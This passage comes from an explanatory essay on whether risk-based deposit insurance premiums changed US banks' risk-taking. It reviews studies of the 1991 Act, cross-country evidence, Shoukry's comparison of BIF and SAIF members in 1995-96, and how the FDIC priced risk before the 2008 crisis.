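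The gain for safe banks needs a different explanation, because banks in 1A paid 23 basis points in 1993, the same as under the flat rate. Investors may have expected a general increase in premiums that would now fall more on weaker banks because of risk-based pricing. They may also have expected those banks to compete less aggressively. Either would make a safe bank's franchise more valuable and give its owners slightly more to lose from a gamble. Still, the price change reflects investors' expectations before any bank had paid a risk-based premium, so it shows that there was an incentive but not that banks responded to it.

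Studies of the whole 1991 Act find a similar pattern. *The Effect of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991* (1996) reports that when the Act passed, shareholders of well-capitalized banks gained, shareholders of undercapitalized banks lost, and shareholders of adequately capitalized banks did neither. The results were similar for large and small banks. Adequately capitalized banks were the group most exposed to higher premiums without heavy restrictions, so the lack of a gain or loss for their shareholders might mean that premiums were a minor part of the Act. However, the FDIC had not yet set the rates, and a 2 percent change in share prices would have been hard to detect.

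Akhigbe and Whyte (2001), in *The impact of FDICIA on bank returns and risk*, come closer to measuring behaviour because they looked at risk as well as returns. They found that the Act generally raised bank share prices and significantly reduced bank risk, most of all at banks that were large, poorly capitalized or heavily exposed to bad loans. Comparisons with two control groups supported the conclusion, so a general fall in stock market volatility is a less likely explanation.

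This is fairly good evidence that the Act as a whole made banks safer, but it doesn't show which part was responsible. Poorly capitalized banks faced higher premiums, tighter supervision and more nervous creditors at the same time. Pressure from creditors could explain why risk fell more at big banks, since those banks had benefited most from rescues, but so could prompt corrective action, since they also had the most capital to rebuild in 1991.

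### Comparisons between countries

Other countries adopted deposit insurance at different times and in different forms, so their reforms did not all coincide with those in the United States. In the best-known comparison, *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?*, Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002) studied 61 countries from 1980 to 1997. They found that formal deposit insurance made banking crises more likely, especially where governments had deregulated interest rates and legal and political institutions were weak. The effect was stronger when insurance covered more deposits, when it had a standing fund and when the government ran it.

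Shoukry says the same study found that risk-based premiums reduce excessive risk-taking, although the study's abstract does not list this among the main results. Even if they do, a banking crisis is an indirect measure of how one bank responds to its premium. A currency collapse can cause a crisis, and individual banks can take excessive risks for years without one occurring.

Hovakimian and colleagues measured risk shifting at individual banks instead. Risk-based premiums were associated with less risk shifting, but their effect on the value of insurance was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for which countries adopt such premiums. The data range from four observations of a single bank in Russia to 309 observations of 42 banks in Denmark. Introducing formal insurance increased the opportunities for risk shifting mainly in countries with little political and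 economic freedom and a lot of corruption, so the quality of government may matter more than the design of the premium.

Cull and colleagues were more negative about premiums, finding that they had little effect in restraining risk, "even when risk-adjusted". They studied how the design of deposit insurance affected the growth and volatility of banking in 37 countries with formal schemes, measuring banking by bank credit and by deposits and similar liabilities, both relative to national income. Generous insurance was associated with more volatile and slower-growing banking unless the country had a strong rule of law and independent supervisors with enough discretion.

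That finding conflicts with the more favourable one from Hovakimian and colleagues, but neither is strong enough to settle the question. Cull and colleagues combined compulsory membership, advance payment, the size of the premium and whether it varied with risk into an index of the demands that insurance places on banks. A country counted as having risk-based premiums whether its riskiest banks paid 3 or 100 basis points more than its safest, so the index could easily miss an effect that only large differences produce. National credit totals are also an indirect measure of risk, since interest rates or trade can make them swing.

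The effect of risk-based premiums is also hard to separate from that of other policies in other countries. Among the 37 countries, those that charged higher premiums were also more likely to vary them with risk, and those that covered more of each deposit charged higher premiums. Cull and colleagues accounted for countries' choice of whether to have formal insurance. But whether to base premiums on risk is a separate choice, and a government that prices risk carefully probably supervises banks carefully too.

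A better test would compare banks that pose the same risk and face the same supervisors, economy and capital rules, but pay different premiums. The United States came close to these conditions by accident in 1995 and 1996, when the FDIC cut premiums for BIF members six quarters before it cut them for SAIF members.

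## What happened when similar institutions faced different premiums in 1995 and 1996?

Shoukry, an FDIC economist, compared members of the two insurance funds and found that institutions with more to gain from a good risk category were more likely to reach or keep one. This is the most direct evidence that risk-based premiums changed behaviour in the 1990s. However, for about three quarters of the BIF members that paid more than the minimum, reaching 1A would have saved 3 basis points under both the old and new schedules, so premiums are unlikely to explain the whole result.

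The study first appeared as an FDIC working paper in 2020. Shoukry published the journal version online in January 2023 and in print in 2024. The figures here are from the journal version unless noted, and few differ much from those in the working paper.

### Why banks' premiums fell first

Each fund had to reach 1.25 percent of insured deposits before its members could pay less. GAO's *Deposit Insurance Funds* (1995) reports that the BIF stood at 1.16 percent at the end of 1994 and the SAIF at 0.27 percent. The SAIF had started in 1989 with no money, and 84 percent of the premiums its members paid through 1993 went to other costs of the thrift crisis. The largest continuing cost was interest on bonds sold in the 1980s to rescue the thrifts' previous insurer. Thrifts' deposits also shrank from $948 billion in 1989 to $711 billion in 1994, so the SAIF had less to charge premiums on. The FDIC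 expected the SAIF to reach 1.25 percent in 2002.

The Bank Insurance Fund (BIF) reached its target reserve ratio in May 1995. The rate for its safest members then fell to 4 basis points and later to zero, while members of the Savings Association Insurance Fund (SAIF) with the same capital and supervisory rating still paid 23. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, complained to Congress that the government was enforcing "two different prices for the same item". He put the cost to SAIF members at about 18 percent of their 1994 pre-tax income.

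Congress ended the disparity by charging SAIF members a one-time fee of 65.7 basis points on their March 1995 deposits, which filled the fund immediately. Shoukry counts six quarters of unequal premiums, from July 1995 to December 1996, but the disparity was only partial in the last quarter. In October, FDIC (1996) proposed applying the new range of 0 to 27 basis points to SAIF deposits from the start of that month and refunding the difference. Thrifts in the SAIF, however, would pay 18 to 27 basis points until the end of the year because their premiums still had to cover the bond interest.

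Equally risky institutions therefore paid different amounts, and a 1989 ban on switching funds stopped them from simply choosing the cheaper one.

### Finding comparable institutions

Thrifts and commercial banks are different businesses, so Shoukry could not just compare the two funds' averages. Shoukry first dropped institutions that opened after 1991, closed before 1998, or changed their owner, charter or fund. Shoukry then calculated each remaining institution's propensity score, the estimated probability that an institution with its characteristics would belong to the SAIF. The characteristics included size, capital, profits, supervisory rating and types of loan, all measured before July 1995.

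An institution with a score near 0 or 1 has few counterparts in the other fund. Shoukry therefore kept only institutions with average scores between 0.1 and 0.9, which left 565 SAIF members and 539 BIF members in both versions of the paper.

| Average in early 1995 | All BIF | All SAIF | Selected BIF | Selected SAIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of institutions | 10,589 | 1,807 | 539 | 565 |
| Home mortgages, share of assets | 17.3% | 50.1% | 39.5% | 46.5% |
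| Business loans, share of assets | 9.1% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Deposits, share of liabilities | 95.2% | 91.3% | 94.1% | 92.8% |
| Return on assets | 1.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The selected BIF members look much more like thrifts than the average bank does, though they still made fewer mortgages and earned more. Shoukry therefore compared changes over time instead of levels:

Outcome = β × (SAIF member after June 1995) + institution's own baseline + effect of the quarter + other characteristics

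The coefficient β measures how much SAIF members' outcomes changed relative to those of BIF members once premiums differed. This change is the effect of premiums only if the two groups' outcomes would otherwise have followed parallel trends. For profits, Shoukry preferred a synthetic control method, which relaxes that assumption by using trends among BIF members to predict what each SAIF member would have earned without the premium difference.

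The sample includes only institutions that survived until the end of 1997. It therefore omits any that took large risks and failed before then, even though risk-based premiums are meant to deter that kind of risk-taking.

### The gap in profits

Over the first year of the disparity, SAIF members' annual return on assets fell by 16.5 basis points relative to that of BIF members (16.7 in the working paper). The relative decline was about a fifth of SAIF members' return just before the disparity. The simpler comparison gave a gap of 19 to 21 basis points.

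A rough calculation suggests that SAIF members avoided little of the cost of their higher premiums. The difference in premiums averaged 21 basis points of deposits over that year, and deposits funded about 84 percent of the selected SAIF members' assets. The direct cost was therefore about 17.6 basis points of assets before tax, or about 12 after tax at a rate of one third. The estimated gap in profits is larger than this after-tax cost, so something else may also have reduced SAIF members' profits, such as tougher competition from banks with lower costs.

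The gap also includes what BIF members gained. SAIF members' rates had not risen, and GAO had predicted a much smaller loss for them. It estimated that a thrift with a 1 percent return on assets would lose 3.9 to 5.8 percent of its after-tax earnings, assuming that banks passed half of their savings on to customers and thrifts matched them.

Large institutions were mostly unaffected. A line that Shoukry fitted to the individual estimates in the working paper implies that the gap shrank by about 8.5 basis points for each tenfold increase in assets. The gap was close to zero at the largest institutions. Shoukry suggests that they relied less on deposits or were better at avoiding the premium. Lower reliance on deposits can't fully explain the result, because a thrift that funded only half its assets with deposits would still have borne about 60 percent of the usual cost.

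Shoukry infers from the profit gap that "relatively minor differentials" in premiums may be enough to discourage excessive risk. But the gap came from a difference of 19 to 23 basis points, while the whole range of the 1993 schedule was 8. If the loss of profit is proportional to the difference in premiums, the gap implies:

| Difference in premium | Lower return on assets | Share of SAIF members' earlier return |
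|---|---|---|
| 3 basis points (1A to 1B or 2A) | 2.4 basis points | 3% |
| 8 basis points (1A to 3C, 1993) | 6.3 basis points | 8% |
| 21 basis points (average disparity) | 16.5 basis points | 20% |
| 27 basis points (1A to 3C, 1996) | 21.2 basis points | 26% |

A healthy bank that risks a slightly worse rating stands to lose 3 percent of its profits (first row), which is much easier to accept than losing 20 percent.

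### Did riskier institutions earn more?

Shoukry tested whether riskier institutions earned more, to find out what a bank would give up by becoming safer. The test used selected institutions that all paid a premium of 23 basis points between 1993 and mid-1995.

Riskier institutions did not earn higher returns. An institution whose capital-to-assets ratio was one percentage point higher had a return on assets about 9 basis points higher. Institutions with a supervisory rating of 2 earned about the same as those with the best rating, 1. Shoukry concludes that pursuing higher returns was not worth a higher premium for the average bank, but notes that it may have been for some.

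This is weak evidence about moral hazard. Profits add to capital, so the link between the two may exist only because profitable institutions became better capitalized. All of these institutions were in 1A, so the comparison is between safe institutions and slightly safer ones. A gamble can also benefit a bank's owners even if it lowers the average return on assets, as in the example of the $100 bank.

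The result is also less clear for SAIF members on their own. In the online appendix, Shoukry estimates that they earned 5.9 basis points more with a rating of 2 than with a rating of 1, though the estimate is only weakly significant. Shoukry describes this as an order of magnitude smaller than the effect of premiums, but it is more than a third of the 16.5-point gap and more than twice the 2.4 points that a 3-point surcharge would cost. Whether the premium outweighs the reward for risk therefore depends heavily on which difference in premiums one uses.

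### Cheaper funding and more lending

SAIF members also softened the effect of higher premiums without becoming safer, by replacing deposits with other borrowing. Shoukry found that between 1993 and 1997, SAIF members' deposits fell by about 1.2 percent of their liabilities relative to BIF members'. Almost all of this money was replaced by "advances", which are loans from the Federal Home Loan Banks, government-sponsored lenders that fund mortgage lending. Advances carried no insurance premium.

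A thrift with $500 million of liabilities would have replaced about $6 million of deposits, saving only about $14,000 a year on a premium of more than $1 million. Thrifts may have been preparing for a longer disparity, since nobody knew when it would end. Some of the shift may also have been unrelated to premiums. Another of Shoukry's results is slight evidence against a shift away from deposits, because SAIF members' deposits grew about 1 percentage point a year faster than BIF members' after adjusting for asset growth.

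The changes in SAIF members' mix of assets were larger. Their loans grew 1.5 percentage points a year faster than those of BIF members, and their holdings of securities grew 8.9 points slower. They also held less cash. Loans usually pay more than securities but are harder to sell quickly, so this shift, which Shoukry calls a "search for yield", earned these institutions more interest and made them less liquid.

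Karels and Weber had argued that higher premiums push banks towards risk, and this comparison supports their idea better than their own data did. But the added risk seems modest. Shoukry found no strong evidence that SAIF members moved into riskier types of loan or that many more of their borrowers fell behind on payments. Most of the change also came shortly before July 1995, so it was a response to premiums only if institutions acted in anticipation of them.

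### Selling deposits to avoid the premium

Some institutions tried to leave the SAIF. Seven companies, including the thrift owner TCF, applied for bank charters to open bank branches at their thrifts' locations and attract the same depositors with higher interest rates. According to TCF's chief executive, insuring its $5 billion of deposits cost between $10 million and $12 million a year, whereas Bank of America had about $200 billion of deposits and owed only $2,000.

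A less obvious method involved banks with deposits in both funds, known as Oakar banks. When a BIF member bought deposits from a thrift, it had to keep paying SAIF premiums on them. The FDIC did not track individual accounts, so it used a formula to decide how much of the bank's total belonged to each fund. If the bank later sold some deposits, the formula treated the seller and the buyer differently:

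- The seller's SAIF deposits fell in proportion to its total deposits.
- The buyer received SAIF deposits only if the sale was larger than the seller's entire stock of BIF deposits.

In Shoukry's example, an Oakar bank has $10 billion of deposits, of which $6 billion count as SAIF deposits and $4 billion as BIF deposits. It sells half of its deposits to a bank that has only BIF deposits.

| SAIF deposits | Before the sale | After selling $5 billion | After selling $4 billion instead |
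|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | $6.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Buyer | $0 | $1.0 billion | $0 |
| Total | $6.0 billion | $4.0 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Annual saving at 23 basis points | – | $4.6 million | $5.5 million |

The $5 billion sale halves the seller's SAIF deposits, but the buyer takes on only the $1 billion by which the sale exceeds the seller's BIF deposits. The other $2 billion moves to the cheaper fund. A smaller sale of $4 billion saves even more, because the buyer then receives no SAIF deposits at all. In general:

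Deposits moved = S × (x ÷ D) − the larger of 0 and x − (D − S)

Here D is the seller's total deposits, S is its SAIF deposits and x is the amount it sells. The saving is greatest when x equals D − S, the seller's BIF deposits.

A sale in mid-1995 followed this pattern closely. Home Savings of America, an Oakar bank with $43.5 billion of deposits, sold more than $8 billion of them to Greenpoint Financial. Home Savings had about $38 billion of SAIF deposits at the start of the year, so the formula predicts that this amount would fall by about $7 billion and Greenpoint's SAIF deposits would rise by about $2.5 billion. Shoukry reports a fall of about $7 billion and a rise of about $3 billion. If the sale accounts for both changes, about $4 billion left the SAIF, which would have saved the two companies around $9 million a year.

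The SAIF premiums of Home Savings's parent later fell from $79.9 million in 1995 to $55.1 million in 1996. Shoukry also attributes much of this fall to the sale, which seems to overstate the sale's effect, since the 1995 figure already included about half a year of savings from it. At 23 basis points, the remaining $31 billion of SAIF deposits would have cost about $71 million in 1996. If the rate fell to zero in October, as the FDIC had proposed, the cost would have been about $53 million, much closer to the actual figure. The lower rate therefore probably explains most of the fall.

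To see whether other banks did the same, Shoukry counted a probable branch sale whenever a BIF member's deposits and number of branches both fell in a quarter. During the disparity, Oakar banks were more likely than other BIF members to make such sales. The relationship was stronger when Shoukry left out small banks and small falls in deposits. Banks sell branches for many reasons, but the timing suggests the premium was one of them.

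The FDIC proposed new rules for Oakar banks in July 1996 and adopted them on 26 November, about five weeks before the disparity ended.

### Did the steeper schedule make institutions safer?

The results so far concern the level of premiums. They don't show whether charging more for risk reduces it, because a SAIF member could not get a BIF member's rate by becoming safer. Shoukry tested this using another difference between the two schedules. The gap between the best and worst categories was 27 basis points for BIF members and still only 8 for SAIF members. If institutions respond to the price of risk, BIF members should have moved to better categories more often, and to worse ones less often, while their schedule was steeper.

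For each pair of consecutive quarters from 1993 to 1997, Shoukry took the institutions outside 1A and estimated:

Chance of moving to a cheaper category = G(α + β × BIF member + γ × other characteristics)

The function G(z) = eᶻ ÷ (1 + eᶻ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. If β is positive, BIF members were more likely to improve than SAIF members with similar capital, ratings and assets. A second set of estimates covers the chance that institutions in 1A would move to a more expensive category, so a negative β supports the theory in that case. For example, a β of −1 would reduce a 2 percent chance of leaving 1A to about 0.7 percent. According to the working paper, each quarter's data included more than 600 institutions outside 1A and more than 10,000 in it.

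Both sets of estimates supported the theory. BIF members outside 1A were significantly more likely than SAIF members to improve around the time of the disparity. BIF members in 1A were significantly less likely to leave it during most quarters of the disparity and the two quarters before. At other times there was usually no significant difference between the funds. One exception in the working paper was improvements in the first quarter of 1997, when both funds were on the same schedule.

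The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Two sets of 19 quarterly estimates would produce about two significant results by chance, but we wouldn't expect those to cluster around the premium disparity and point in the predicted direction. It is harder to judge how much the difference in premiums mattered in practice, because Shoukry plots the coefficients but doesn't convert them into numbers of institutions.

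### Most institutions faced the same next step

The steeper schedule did not raise the price of every move. The next table compares the difference in premiums between pairs of categories under the two schedules, in basis points:

| Categories | SAIF schedule | BIF schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1A and 1B, or 1A and 2A | 3 | 3 |
| 2A and 2B | 3 | 7 |
| 1B and 1C | 3 | 14 |
| 1A and 1C | 6 | 17 |
| 2B and 2C | 1 | 14 |
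| 3B and 2B, or 3B and 3A | 1 | 14 |

The working paper uses the last row to illustrate the stronger incentive. An undercapitalized BIF member in the middle supervisory group (category 3B) could save 14 basis points by improving its capital or its rating, compared with 1 basis point before. But at the end of 1995, 0.0 percent of the institutions in each fund were in that category. The journal version leaves out the example.

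The first row applied to far more institutions. At the end of 1995, 6.5 percent of BIF members were outside 1A. About three quarters of them were in 1B or 2A, and reaching 1A lowered their premium by 3 basis points under either schedule. Most institutions that left 1A probably also moved to 1B or 2A first, which raised their premium by 3 basis points whichever fund they belonged to.

Based on their risk categories at the end of 1995, BIF members outside 1A paid an average of 6.9 basis points above the minimum premium. Under the SAIF schedule, they would have paid an average of 3.8 basis points above that schedule's minimum. The difference came entirely from the quarter of these institutions in categories worse than 1B and 2A.

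An institution might still have responded if it looked more than one step ahead. Suppose a BIF member in 1B had a 10 percent chance of slipping to 1C. The expected cost of that fall was 1.4 basis points under the steeper schedule, compared with 0.3 under the old one. For a bank with $500 million of deposits, the difference is worth $55,000 a year, which is a modest reason to improve. Managers may also have disliked going from no premium to a small one more than going from 23 basis points to 26.

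If institutions responded only to the moves whose price had changed, the effect in 1A should have been limited. For example, if a quarter of the institutions leaving 1A would have gone straight to a category with a larger surcharge, and the steeper schedule stopped all of them, the number leaving would fall by a quarter, or a β of about −0.3. A stronger effect would mean that institutions also avoided moves whose price had not changed, or that something other than the schedule was responsible.

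Shoukry's article does not discuss this problem. Its appendix repeats the results on profits, funding and lending with several other samples, but not the test of whether institutions changed category. A more convincing test would compare institutions in 1C, which could save 14 basis points instead of the previous 3 by reaching 1B, with those in 1B, whose reward for improving had not changed. If premiums caused the improvement, it should appear mostly in 1C. However, the shares in each category imply that only about 95 BIF members and 15 SAIF members were in 1C, which is probably too few for a reliable answer.

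### Other reasons the funds might differ

The test of category changes also lacks the study's main protection against misleading comparisons, which is to compare only institutions with similar propensity scores. Few of those institutions were outside 1A, which is presumably why Shoukry did not apply the restriction. The test therefore compares commercial banks in general with thrifts in general. The estimates adjust for mortgages, capital and other characteristics, but an event in 1995 that hurt thrifts more than banks could still produce the same pattern.

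BIF members may have moved into better categories partly because they paid lower premiums, even if no manager responded to the steeper schedule. Paying less raised their profits, which add to capital, and earnings are also a component of the supervisory rating.

The one-time charge on SAIF members creates a similar problem in the third quarter of 1996. The charge was 65.7 basis points of deposits, or about 0.55 percent of assets before tax for the average selected SAIF member. A thrift with capital of 5.3 percent of assets could have dropped below the 5 percent required for the well-capitalized group, and so left 1A, without taking any new risk. Shoukry ended the profit comparison before that quarter to avoid this distortion, but included the quarter in the test of category changes.

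Supervision differed too. The Office of Thrift Supervision examined most thrifts, while other agencies examined commercial banks. If thrift examiners were slower than bank examiners to raise ratings as the industry recovered, or quicker to lower them, BIF members would have looked more responsive to premiums than they were. Adjusting for an institution's previous rating doesn't solve this, because examiners could still have differed in how readily they changed that rating.

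Some of the differences appeared before July 1995, which Shoukry attributes to anticipation. That is reasonable, because GAO publicly forecast a disparity of 19.5 basis points in March, and with examinations only about once a year, an institution that wanted a better rating by the summer had to start early. But allowing for anticipation also makes the theory harder to disprove, since differences before, during and shortly after the disparity can all count as support. Anticipation should also have affected SAIF members, especially after September 1996, when they knew they would soon move to the steeper schedule.

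Finally, a premium category is only a rough measure of risk. An institution can move to a better category just because examiners become more confident about the economy. It can also take risks that neither its capital ratios nor its rating fully reflects. SAIF members held less cash and made more loans during the disparity, and they could do both without leaving 1A.

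## Did banks that paid the minimum take more risk?

Some did. Banks in 1A varied widely in risk, and roughly five in six of the banks that failed between 2007 and 2011 were probably in that category at the end of 2006. It is much less clear that banks in 1A took more risk because doing so didn't raise their premiums.

In its annual report for 1999, when more than 9,500 institutions were paying nothing for deposit insurance, the FDIC predicted that many of the failures in the next downturn would come from among them. It expected some of these failures to be random, and considered that acceptable in order to keep supervision light. But it thought others might come from types of bank that the system was subsidizing, such as new banks, fast-growing banks and banks with a supervisory rating of 2 instead of 1. The distinction matters because an insurer can charge only for types of risk it can identify.

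### How much risk varied within 1A

In 2006, Congress let the FDIC charge these banks again, so the agency needed a way to rank them. Hardly any banks had failed in recent years, so it predicted downgrades instead. For each bank with less than $10 billion of assets, it estimated the chance that a rating of 1 or 2 would fall to 3 or worse within a year. The FDIC proposal used data from 1984 to 2004 on examiners' ratings of individual areas, such as management, and on six financial ratios:

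- core capital
- loans 30 to 89 days late
- loans in more serious trouble
- loan write-offs
- profit before tax
- volatile funding, such as large deposits that might leave quickly

At the end of 2005, excluding new banks, 45 percent of the banks had a predicted chance of downgrade of 3 percent or less, and 5 percent had a chance of 16 percent or more. Most banks with a rating of 1 were in the safest group and most with a rating of 2 were not, as the 1999 report had suggested.

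Later failures broadly confirmed the ranking. Garnett and colleagues report how often banks failed within five years, using data from 2007 to 2012. By then, the FDIC had renamed 1A "Risk Category I" and merged the other eight categories into three. The last column gives estimated fair premiums in basis points, using the same formula and 15 percent loss rate as before.

| Group | Failed within five years | Fair premium |
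|---|---|---|
| Category I, safest quarter | 0.51% | 1.5 |
| Category I, second quarter | 0.83% | 2.5 |
| Category I, third quarter | 1.99% | 6 |
| Category I, riskiest quarter | 4.57% | 14 |
| Category II | 4.82% | 14 |

Banks in the riskiest quarter of the lowest-premium category failed nine times as often as those in the safest quarter, and almost as often as banks in the next category. Fair premiums differed by about 12 basis points within the category, but until 2006 a bank that no longer qualified for it paid only 3 basis points more.

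The table probably makes the ranking look better than it was before the crisis. Much of the data comes from 2009 or later, when late loans and losses had already exposed many of the weak banks.

### New and fast-growing banks

Donald Powell told Congress that 1,100 new banks had never paid for insurance on their $262 billion of deposits. He complained, correctly, that older, slower-growing banks were subsidizing them. If all those deposits were insured and new to the system, the fund needed about $3.3 billion to cover them at its target of 1.25 percent, and the new banks had contributed none of it. The 2006 reforms gave established banks about $4.7 billion of credits to compensate them for their past contributions, according to Garnett and colleagues.

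This complaint was about who had paid for the fund, and it would have been just as valid if every new bank had been perfectly safe. The credits addressed the complaint without charging any bank more for taking risks.

But new banks were also riskier. The FDIC's *Crisis and Response*, a history of the 2008–2013 banking crisis, found that 15 percent of the banks chartered between 2000 and 2006 later failed, compared with 5 percent of older banks. Some of the new banks had moved into much riskier business than they had described when they applied for insurance.

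Free insurance is probably not the main reason new banks failed more often. New banks usually lose money while they build up their business, and they also failed more often in the crisis of the 1980s, when every bank paid the same positive rate. A zero rate gives banks no more incentive to take risk than any other flat rate. In Shoukry's comparison of the two funds, the institutions still paying 23 basis points shifted towards loans, while those whose premiums had fallen did not.

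Free insurance can explain only a small part of the rapid growth. A bank that took in another $100 million of deposits would owe an extra $50,000 a year at a rate of 5 basis points and nothing extra at a zero rate. That saving makes growth cheaper, but it is very little compared with the income from $100 million of loans.

The FDIC considered a surcharge for fast growth in 2006 but rejected it, partly because premiums would now rise with deposits. It did decide to charge new banks at least the top rate in the lowest-risk category. Garnett and colleagues present this as part of the 2006 changes, but an FDIC summary of the rules shows it applied only from 2010, and generally only to banks less than five years old. A bank chartered before 2005 would therefore never have paid it. Many of the new banks that failed did so in their fourth to seventh years, so the charge came too late for most of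 them.

### How supervisors had rated the banks that failed

The FDIC history follows the banks that had a rating of 1 or 2 at the end of 2006. Nearly all of them were in 1A. A year earlier, according to the FDIC, only 54 of the 8,412 institutions with those ratings did not meet the well-capitalized standard.

The failure rates that the history gives for groups of these banks imply that about 4.3 percent of them failed within five years, which would be about 350 of the 417 bank failures from 2007 to 2011. The estimate assumes that about 95 percent of all banks had a rating of 1 or 2, as they did at the end of 2005. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010, so the estimate mainly reflects how banks were classified two to four years before they failed.

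Ratings worsened as failure approached. The FDIC keeps a "problem list" of banks with a rating of 4 or 5, and its length limits how many of the 140 banks that failed in 2009 could already have had such a rating:

| | End of 2006 | End of 2007 | End of 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before failure | 2 to 3 years | 1 to 2 years | Up to 1 year |
| All banks on the problem list | 50 | 76 | 252 |
| Banks failing in 2009 that were not on the list | At least 90 | At least 64 | Possibly none |

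These figures don't show exactly how many banks were in 1A, because a bank that was not on the list could still have had a rating of 3. But many banks kept a tolerable rating until a year or two before they failed. Even in 2008 the ratings were out of date because the FDIC had too few examiners. The FDIC believes ratings caught up with banks' condition by about the third quarter of 2009. By the time a worse rating raised a bank's premium, the bank had usually already made the loans that caused it to fail.

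Supervisors were also slow to downgrade some very large institutions. IndyMac, a thrift with $32 billion of assets, specialized in unconventional mortgages. Until mid-2007 the FDIC considered its risk at most somewhat elevated, in line with its favourable ratings. IndyMac failed in July 2008. Washington Mutual, which had $307 billion of assets, decided in 2005 to move into subprime and other risky mortgages. Its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, still rated it favourably in early 2008 and had repeatedly refused to let the FDIC put more staff on site. An agreement between the agencies required the FDIC to show that an institution was risky before getting the access it needed to judge the risk. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008.

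### What the failed banks had in common

Most of the banks that failed or got into serious trouble had made too many badly judged property loans, especially loans to buy land and build on it. Many had also grown quickly or relied on wholesale funding, which includes short-term borrowing and brokered deposits (those an outside firm places with a bank for a fee). The FDIC took the banks rated 1 or 2 at the end of 2006, ranked them on each of these features, and followed them for five years. The table shows what happened to the top tenth in each ranking.

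| Top tenth of banks by | Failed | Failed or fell to a rating of 3, 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and land loans relative to capital | 22.3% | 75.3% |
| Growth in assets during 2006 | 16.4% | 64.2% |
| Wholesale funding relative to assets | 11.8% | 59.5% |

Fewer than 2 percent of banks failed in the tenth with the least construction lending, compared with 22.3 percent in the tenth with the most. The higher rate is not far below the 28.84 percent that the FDIC had found for banks in 3C, the worst category, from 1985 to 2000. In 2006, a 3C bank paid a premium of 27 basis points, while a well-rated construction lender paid nothing.

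The FDIC had therefore systematically undercharged certain types of bank in this category, and many of these failures were not the random errors it had been willing to accept in 1999. Picking out construction lending after a housing crash involves some hindsight, but not much, because such loans had a record of going bad in downturns and property lending had played a major part in the crisis of the 1980s.

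Still, more than three quarters of the banks with the heaviest construction lending survived the five years. The FDIC attributes much of the difference between the survivors and the failures to how carefully banks chose borrowers and controlled risk, which published accounts don't show. Its inspector general reviewed six failed FDIC-supervised banks with more than $5 billion of assets. It found serious weaknesses in risk management at all six, and at five it found or suspected irregularities that may have involved fraud or abuse by insiders. A premium based on financial ratios would not have reflected much of this.

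### Could the FDIC have ranked the banks better?

When the FDIC changed its pricing for small banks in 2016, it tested how well the new method and the previous one would have ranked banks before and during the crisis. It used an accuracy ratio, which is 1 if every bank that fails within three years ranks as riskier than every bank that survives, and 0 if the ranking is no better than chance. Garnett and colleagues report the results:

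| Ranking at the end of | Previous method | 2016 method |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 2007 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 2008 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 2009 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The previous method worked poorly before the crisis was obvious, when a warning would have been most useful, but worked well afterward. It distinguished among banks more finely than the nine categories in force until 2006, because it also ranked banks within the lowest category. If the nine-category system put 5 percent of banks outside 1A and those banks accounted for about 15 percent of later failures, it would have scored only about 0.1.

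The FDIC used data from 2006 to test the method it adopted for large banks in 2011. The new measures would have predicted the agency's own ranking of large banks' risk at the end of 2009 more than twice as well as the old ones. The FDIC used its own ranking, based partly on expert judgment, because there had been too few large-bank failures to test predictions of failure.

These tests overstate how well the new methods work, because the FDIC designed the methods after the crisis and fitted them to data that included it. The 2016 model used banks' accounts up to 2011 and failures up to 2014. The previous method's score of 0.35 is a better guide to what more finely graded premiums could have achieved at the time, because the FDIC had developed most of that method before the crisis.

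That method did badly because it relied on signs of trouble that are hard to find in a boom. A bank that is expanding its construction lending has many new loans, few late ones and high profits, so it looks safe. The FDIC recognized in its 2006 proposal that high earnings can signal risk, and considered leaving them out. The final version kept earnings, dropped volatile funding, and included no measure of growth or construction lending. The 2016 method added measures of growth, brokered deposits and the riskiness of a bank's types of loan. It also estimated the chance of failure directly, which the FDIC could not do in 2006 because it lacked recent failures to study.

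### Would a finer price have prevented the risk?

Risk-based premiums might have restrained these banks by giving them a financial incentive to limit risk. In 2001 the FDIC warned that leaving most banks without risk-based prices "can encourage imprudent risk-taking". Construction loans grew from 4 to 15 percent of small banks' lending between 1996 and 2006, while 1A banks paid nothing for deposit insurance. The threat of failure may not deter a banker who is convinced that the loans are safe, but a premium would still cost the bank money.

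The FDIC had some of the information it needed. According to its history of the crisis, a model it used to find banks vulnerable to a property crash had flagged the growth in construction lending. In March 2005, staff warned the agency's risk committee that the housing boom could end in "a systemic bust".

But a housing boom in the same years would have made construction lending attractive at almost any likely premium. In 2002 the FDIC also set out to cut by 20 percent the time it spent examining small banks rated 1 or 2, and it later asked for further cuts. Banks in 1A therefore faced less scrutiny as well as no charge for risk, and we can't tell from the growth in their lending which mattered more.

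The effect of a charge on construction lending would have depended heavily on its size. Applying the earlier formula to the 22.3 percent failure rate gives a fair premium of about 67 basis points for the heaviest construction lenders. A bank with $500 million of deposits and $100 million of construction loans would have paid $3.35 million a year, or more than 3 percent of those loans, a cost few lenders could ignore. A surcharge of 2 basis points would have cost it $100,000 a year, or 0.1 percent of the loans.

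Before the crisis, the FDIC had little basis for the larger figure. The failure rate for 1A as a whole from 1985 to 2000 implied a premium of about 2 basis points. When staff reviewed construction lending around Atlanta in 2003, they found weaknesses in how banks managed the risk but concluded that the region's growing population would support demand for the houses. Atlanta later had one of the highest bank failure rates in the country.

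It is well established that the categories missed a great deal of risk, and a charge of 67 basis points would quite likely have reduced it. The argument is weakest in assuming that the FDIC would have imposed such a charge. It would have had to impose it on banks that examiners considered sound, while the industry was reporting record profits. No insured bank failed from mid-2004 to early 2007.

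## Do differences of a few basis points change what banks do?

Differences of a few basis points change some bank decisions. Between 2011 and 2016, small banks with slightly higher premiums kept less money at the Federal Reserve and lent more to other banks. A larger premium increase in 2009 may also have reduced lending to the public. Neither response shows that banks made themselves safer to earn a lower rate, and the shift toward lending to other banks made them slightly riskier.

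### Rates since 2007

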